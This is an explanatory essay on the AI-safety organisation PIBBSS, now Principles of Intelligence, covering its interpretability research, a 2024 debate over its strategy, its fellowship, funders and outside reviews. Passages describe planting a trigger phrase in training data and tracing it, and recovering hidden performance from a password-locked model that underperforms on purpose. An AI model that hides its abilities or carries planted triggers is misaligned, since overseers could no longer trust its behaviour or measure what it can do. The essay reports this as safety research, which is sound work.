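Mack and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of faithfulness by changing the model itself. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a trained network, but the network may not use them. In their ParityTransformer, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Its input is always a combination of a few features from a long, fixed list, so anything the MLP responds to must be in that list.

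Storing such a list for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from its position in the list. It writes the position as a binary number and counts the ones in a chosen set of digits. Whether the count is even or odd sets the sign of one coordinate, and repeating this with different sets of digits gives the whole direction. With 1,024 dimensions, the method can produce about a million directions, and no two overlap by more than about 0.06, where 1 means identical. The construction comes from the theory of error-correcting codes and draws little on renormalization, so PIRAMID evidently uses "physics-informed" quite loosely.

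The researchers trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. The larger one needed 6.7 times as much text as an ordinary transformer to reach about the same accuracy, and took longer to process each token. They estimated that training took 8 to 14 times as much compute overall as for an ordinary model. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times estimated earlier for networks with very few connections, another design meant to be interpretable, but it would still be a very large increase for a company training a leading model.

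The results were mostly better than those from sparse autoencoders on ordinary models. Mack and colleagues could change the model's answers on three well-studied tasks by editing fewer features. The ParityTransformer also had almost no "feature absorption", in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken its place, such as an "animal" feature that stays off for dogs. But its features scored 0.80 on an automated test of how easily people could describe them, below the 0.86 and 0.89 of two kinds of autoencoder. The design ensures that the MLP uses the features, but not that a person can understand them. It also doesn't put the bottleneck in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. When the researchers tried that, the features were harder to interpret.

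As a practical test, they also retrained the smaller model on text in which they had planted the word "confidential" after "deploy" in 1,024 places, then used its features to search for the 100 altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. The features worked about as well as those from an autoencoder and didn't require training one. But most of the retrieved documents were clean, so the method is far from reliably tracing a model's bad behavior to its source.

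## The objection that PIBBSS should stay a home for unusual ideas

Nobody commented on PIBBSS's April 2024 hiring post, and the debate over its new strategy began only that September. Kidd had given PIBBSS $25,000 and explained the donation on LessWrong in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024). Kidd warmly recommended PIBBSS but had one main worry, that it might be moving away from risky basic research toward "more mainstream AI interpretability". Ammann, Teixeira and Nešić replied, as did the leader of that summer's fellowship and one of its mentors.

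### Why Kidd gave the money

Kidd estimated that about half the technical research at MATS, Kidd's own program, is basic and half is applied, such as work on overseeing and controlling AI systems. Kidd thought this mix was a better overall strategy for reducing AI risk than PIBBSS's. But MATS and the AI companies were already doing that work, so another organization could add more by supporting research they neglected.

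Kidd expected much of this research to fail, and the rest to matter most if events took an unexpected turn. Many researchers hope to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI just capable enough to take over much of the alignment work. Basic research becomes more valuable if that plan fails, if AI abilities jump suddenly, or if human-level AI takes longer than expected, which would give slow research time to mature.

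A commenter named James doubted the first part of this argument. Every prominent approach to alignment relies on a slow "takeoff", in which AI takes a while to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. James expected that even if theorists did good work on the fast case, AI companies would still use the easier methods, which would probably be fine in a slow takeoff and fatal in a fast one. The theory would help only if it made it so clear that a fast takeoff was coming that companies stopped, or if it worked so well that they preferred it even in the slow case, and James thought both were unlikely.

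Kidd replied that the case for theoretical work depended less on takeoff speed than on how much time was left. One favorable scenario was a long slump in AI progress. In another, people would build alignment MVPs, ban superintelligence for a while, and have those AIs work on alignment during the ban. Existing theory would then help the human overseers judge the AIs' output. James found this second scenario the most persuasive argument for the theoretical work. It also demands less of the theory than the original argument did, since the theory only has to be good enough to check the AIs' answers.

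Kidd's other main reason was the hope that PIBBSS would train more "Connectors", MATS's term for researchers who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Connectors often take years to develop and few employers advertise for them, but the successful ones tend to found organizations and become well known in the field. MATS mostly produces "Iterators", who are good at improving existing methods, because it lasts only ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and picks people to suit its mentors' existing interests.

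As evidence that PIBBSS could do this, Kidd named Shai's work on computational mechanics, Weil's on tort law, and Martín Soto's on decision theory. Soto studied "logical updatelessness", roughly whether an agent should follow a plan it would have chosen before working out some mathematical fact. Part of the appeal was that the three projects had almost nothing in common.

The two reasons support slightly different kinds of organization. A home for unusual ideas can host a theorist who never runs an experiment, but a Connector has to run experiments or work closely with people who do. Ammann agreed with Kidd about Connectors, and bringing theory and experiment together, as she wanted to do, is a fairly direct way to train them.

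### How much interpretability is too much

The mentor, whom Ammann called Joseph, worked on mechanistic interpretability and expected many people to consider that work mainstream. Joseph pointed out that hosting some interpretability work is very different from hosting only interpretability work, and thought PIBBSS was very unlikely to do that. Joseph wanted 10–20% of fellows to do experimental work, about half of them in interpretability.

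Joseph also disagreed that these fellows might as well go to MATS. He argued that a very selective program that ranks applicants by competence will probably admit people with less varied backgrounds, and that PIBBSS could take people whom MATS would reject. He thought interpretability was still young enough to need their ideas. At the PIBBSS retreat, he had seen experimenters pick up ideas from theorists, and theorists hear about real systems they did not study themselves.

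Ammann favored a slightly lower share of 10–15% for experimental machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry about losing something essential to PIBBSS, especially since MATS already existed. So she shared Kidd's concern to some extent and disagreed mainly about how close PIBBSS was to the danger.

But these percentages apply only to the fellowship. The April post was about how PIBBSS would use its staff and choose its research bets, and nobody suggested a limit on either. PIBBSS could have kept every cohort below 20% and still devoted all its in-house research to interpretability.

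Teixeira wrote that "blue-sky" research, in the sense of looking for new concepts without pressure for early applications, was still PIBBSS's central focus, and that the recent changes were "updates to the founding vision, as opposed to full on departures". Teixeira preferred quick experiments on current models, but did not want to impose this on the fellowship. Teixeira also thought the case for PIBBSS to host theoretical alignment research was stronger because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years a leading center of such research, had recently changed direction.

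Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether a program with these preferences would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Scholl agreed that most work that founds a new field involves some contact with evidence, but argued that this contact often looks nothing like the normal science of its time. Scholl found it hard to imagine any of the three describing their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems.

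Teixeira answered that PIBBSS would admit them, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had learned a lot from the industrial technology of their day. That is a good answer for Carnot, who was trying to understand steam engines, and for Shannon, who worked for a telephone company. Teixeira did not discuss Darwin, who is the harder case. Darwin had plenty of evidence but worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it, and few programs that prize quick feedback would have waited that long.

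In the same answer, Teixeira explained that PIBBSS takes more risk with the fellowship than with the affiliate program. A selection committee considers fellowship applicants and mentors make the final choice, which leaves room for odd projects. PIBBSS had designed the affiliate program for "lower variance", and its selections reflected the tastes of Teixeira and the horizon-scanning team more closely. This concedes part of Kidd's point, because PIBBSS was putting more of its resources into the program that was less likely to accept unusual work.

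Kidd also had reservations about how PIBBSS chose people. MATS had found selection hard, and choosing among speculative projects seemed even harder, so Kidd urged PIBBSS to publish its selection methods and ask for criticism. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed and thought PIBBSS did not do this very well. Von Stengel also agreed that PIBBSS should "embrace the weird", but wanted critics from outside AI safety as well, and regretted that the field had no venue devoted mainly to basic research. Unlike Kidd, von Stengel expected basic research to help in a wide range of futures, including with near-term safety work.

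Nešić said that alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS well read fellowship applications and assessed trial work, and that applicants were then interviewed and matched with mentors. As applications increased, PIBBSS raised its standard, so the number passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years. It found affiliates through personal recommendations and very limited public calls, and looked mainly for a record of excellent research. That seems sensible for a handful of expensive positions, but it is a poor way to find people with unusual ideas, because they are less likely to know anyone who could recommend them.

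### Variety in the fellowship since 2024

The 2024 cohort, which was finishing its projects when Kidd wrote, shows how much the percentages depend on definitions. Of its twelve fellows, only Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, had a project that was plainly mechanistic interpretability. He studied sparse autoencoders and found that the features they identify do not appear independently of each other. By this count, interpretability made up 8% of the cohort, within Joseph's range.

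Yet at least two other fellows studied language models directly. Aron Vallinder looked at how cooperation evolves among them, and Baram Sosis tried to measure what they believe while they reason. That brings the total to at least three of the twelve projects, or 25%, which is more than Ammann's limit for experimental machine learning. About half of the twelve concerned language models in some way, including one on how to look for consciousness in them.

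In its retrospective, PIBBSS reported more engagement with present-day AI systems than in 2023. It also planned to "better balance research direction diversity", and called such diversity the program's usual strength. PIBBSS did not say which directions it had too few of, but these statements are still the best evidence that Kidd's observation had some basis.

But the cohort was varied. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the theory of how complex models learn. Mateusz Bagiński studied concepts such as goals and agency without experiments, and Shaun Raviv, a journalist, spent the summer learning about AI safety so he could write about it. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave at least 7 out of 10, and one considered a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". These are respectable results, but a program that accepts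 many failures in exchange for a few large successes should hope for some papers near the top.

PrincInt has continued to recruit widely, seeking researchers from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics, political theory and other fields for its summer 2026 fellowship in London. One mentor offered projects in the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a mathematical program that PIBBSS had listed in its funding memo among the purely theoretical work it tended to differ from. Teixeira had promised that the fellowship would host research like this, outside the organization's own taste.

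The first winter PIBBSS fellowship, in Cape Town, runs from November 2026 to February 2027 and has about 20 places. Its call for applicants also mentions ecology, linguistics, media studies and the humanities. This shows only whom PrincInt wants to attract, and a list of the fellows and their projects would be better evidence. But an organization that wanted to narrow its fellowship would have little reason to ask media scholars to apply, or to run the program twice a year.

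Some of the more specialized training has moved elsewhere. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertised a joint residency that offered mathematicians and physicists stipends of $6,000 to $15,000. In 2026 that pilot grew into a month-long course and a three-month fellowship, and Iliad's *Announcement* presents both as Iliad's own programs. This gives mathematicians who want to work on alignment another route, which should leave more room for others in the PIBBSS fellowship.

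### Whether the research is mainstream

Kidd was concerned that PIBBSS would duplicate what others were already doing. Kidd never objected to interpretability itself, and counted it as basic research when describing MATS.

Since then, part of the mainstream has moved away from the kind of research PrincInt does. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that over the past year it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a practical safety problem and measure their progress on test tasks, and it urged others to do the same. The ambitious version still has supporters elsewhere. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the program is not dead and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful explanations. But by 2026 fewer people were competing to do such work, so PrincInt's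 bet was more unusual than Kidd had reason to expect in 2024.

*Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, PrincInt's account of its April 2026 workshop, distinguishes the organization's approach from standard interpretability, which in PrincInt's view falls short of full faithfulness. PrincInt starts from physics, and few other interpretability teams begin with renormalization.

Parts of PIRAMID look much more conventional. PrincInt's *PIRAMID Progress and Plans* describes a method for finding small changes to a model's weights that strongly affect its behavior. PIRAMID's researchers tested it on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that performed well only when given a password. Using fewer than 64 prompts, they recovered 85% of the hidden performance without the password. This is useful safety research, and a pragmatic team might well have done it. Two of PIRAMID's papers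 also appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, so specialists evidently recognize the work as part of their field.

PIRAMID's theory is therefore fairly unusual, but its applications are much less so. Even the theory is narrower than what Kidd wanted to protect, because it is all about neural networks. Nobody in the division is likely to write the next paper on tort law, so if PrincInt supports such work, it will almost certainly do so through the fellowship.

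### Where the money went

Kidd suspected that mainstream interpretability would be easier to fund, but also wrote that the large funders were moving away from both interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of how ideal agents reason). These claims are hard to reconcile, and the later grants don't suggest that PIBBSS had to abandon its fellowship to get money.

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in AI safety, had earlier recommended $239,000 for the summer fellowship. In April 2025 it recommended three more grants for the fellowship, totaling $1,686,290, according to *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* by Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The new money was about seven times the earlier grant. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 for each additional fellow, it would cover 56 places, but the true number must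 be lower because a fellowship also has fixed costs such as staff.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended up to another $1,014,000 for PIBBSS in 2025. PIBBSS had already received $20,000 of this as an advance grant. The rest was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar, up to $994,000, until 30 June 2026. The award was for general support, so PIBBSS could spend it on fellows or on its own research.

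PrincInt names three funders for PIRAMID, without giving amounts: the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, also advertised two-year postdoctoral research jobs outside the division, with salaries of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. These jobs cover renormalization, theories of deep learning and related mathematics.

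So funders supported both kinds of work, and the largest grant with a stated purpose went to the fellowship. This is evidence that the research bets didn't leave the fellowship short of money. But the grants don't show how the staff divide their time, which may matter just as much in such a small organization.

### Outside assessments

Outsiders have continued to judge the organization mostly by the people it brings into the field. In a comment on PIBBSS's fundraising page in early 2026, Leech wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turned out to have started there. Leech also looked forward to the fellows' conceptual work during a "theory revival". Leech is sympathetic to PIBBSS and disclosed the admissions work as a conflict of interest, but had also seen many of the applicants.

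Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was more reserved in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He listed Principles of Intelligence among "talent funnels", more than a year after it began moving toward its own research. He saw "some hits", singling out Weil, but thought that an organization that had supported so many people should have had bigger ones by then. He still considered it a better bet than many similar programs, because it starts with relatively senior people, most of whom then find positions that need no further support.

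Mowshowitz gave the recommendation a "low" confidence rating. That is less harsh than it sounds, because most charities did not make the list at all and Mowshowitz was skeptical of spending more on talent programs in general. The review was also not entirely separate from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's award, since Mowshowitz was one of three evaluators in the group that recommended $1,002,000 of the award. The Fund publishes only the group's total, so it isn't clear how much of that reflected Mowshowitz's own view.

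The complaint about too few large successes can support either side. Weil's work, the success Mowshowitz praised by name, came from the broad fellowship that Kidd wanted to protect. But if several years of broad recruiting produced too few large successes, that is also a reason to try something else, and Ammann gave a similar reason for changing the strategy.

### Whether there is time

In its 2024 funding memo, PIBBSS gave serious weight to superintelligence arriving in 3 to 15 years. The early end of that range, 2027, is now very close, while the late end would leave more than a decade for basic science.

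If the early end is right, both sides of the argument are short of time. Kidd thought a Connector ideally needs 12 to 24 months of training, so someone who began in Cape Town in November 2026 would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. PIRAMID's targets for the next 6 to 12 months are steps toward a science of neural networks, and meeting all of them would still leave most of that science unfinished.

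Short timelines weaken Kidd's case by making it less likely that basic research will have time to mature. But superintelligence might come soon because AI had taken over AI research, and such an "intelligence explosion" was one of the situations where Kidd thought unusual ideas might be critical. What remains of the case then depends heavily on Kidd's reply to James. If AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, people will need an independent way to tell whether the results are any good. Theory from the fellowship or from PIRAMID could help with that long before it is complete, if someone slows down enough to use it.
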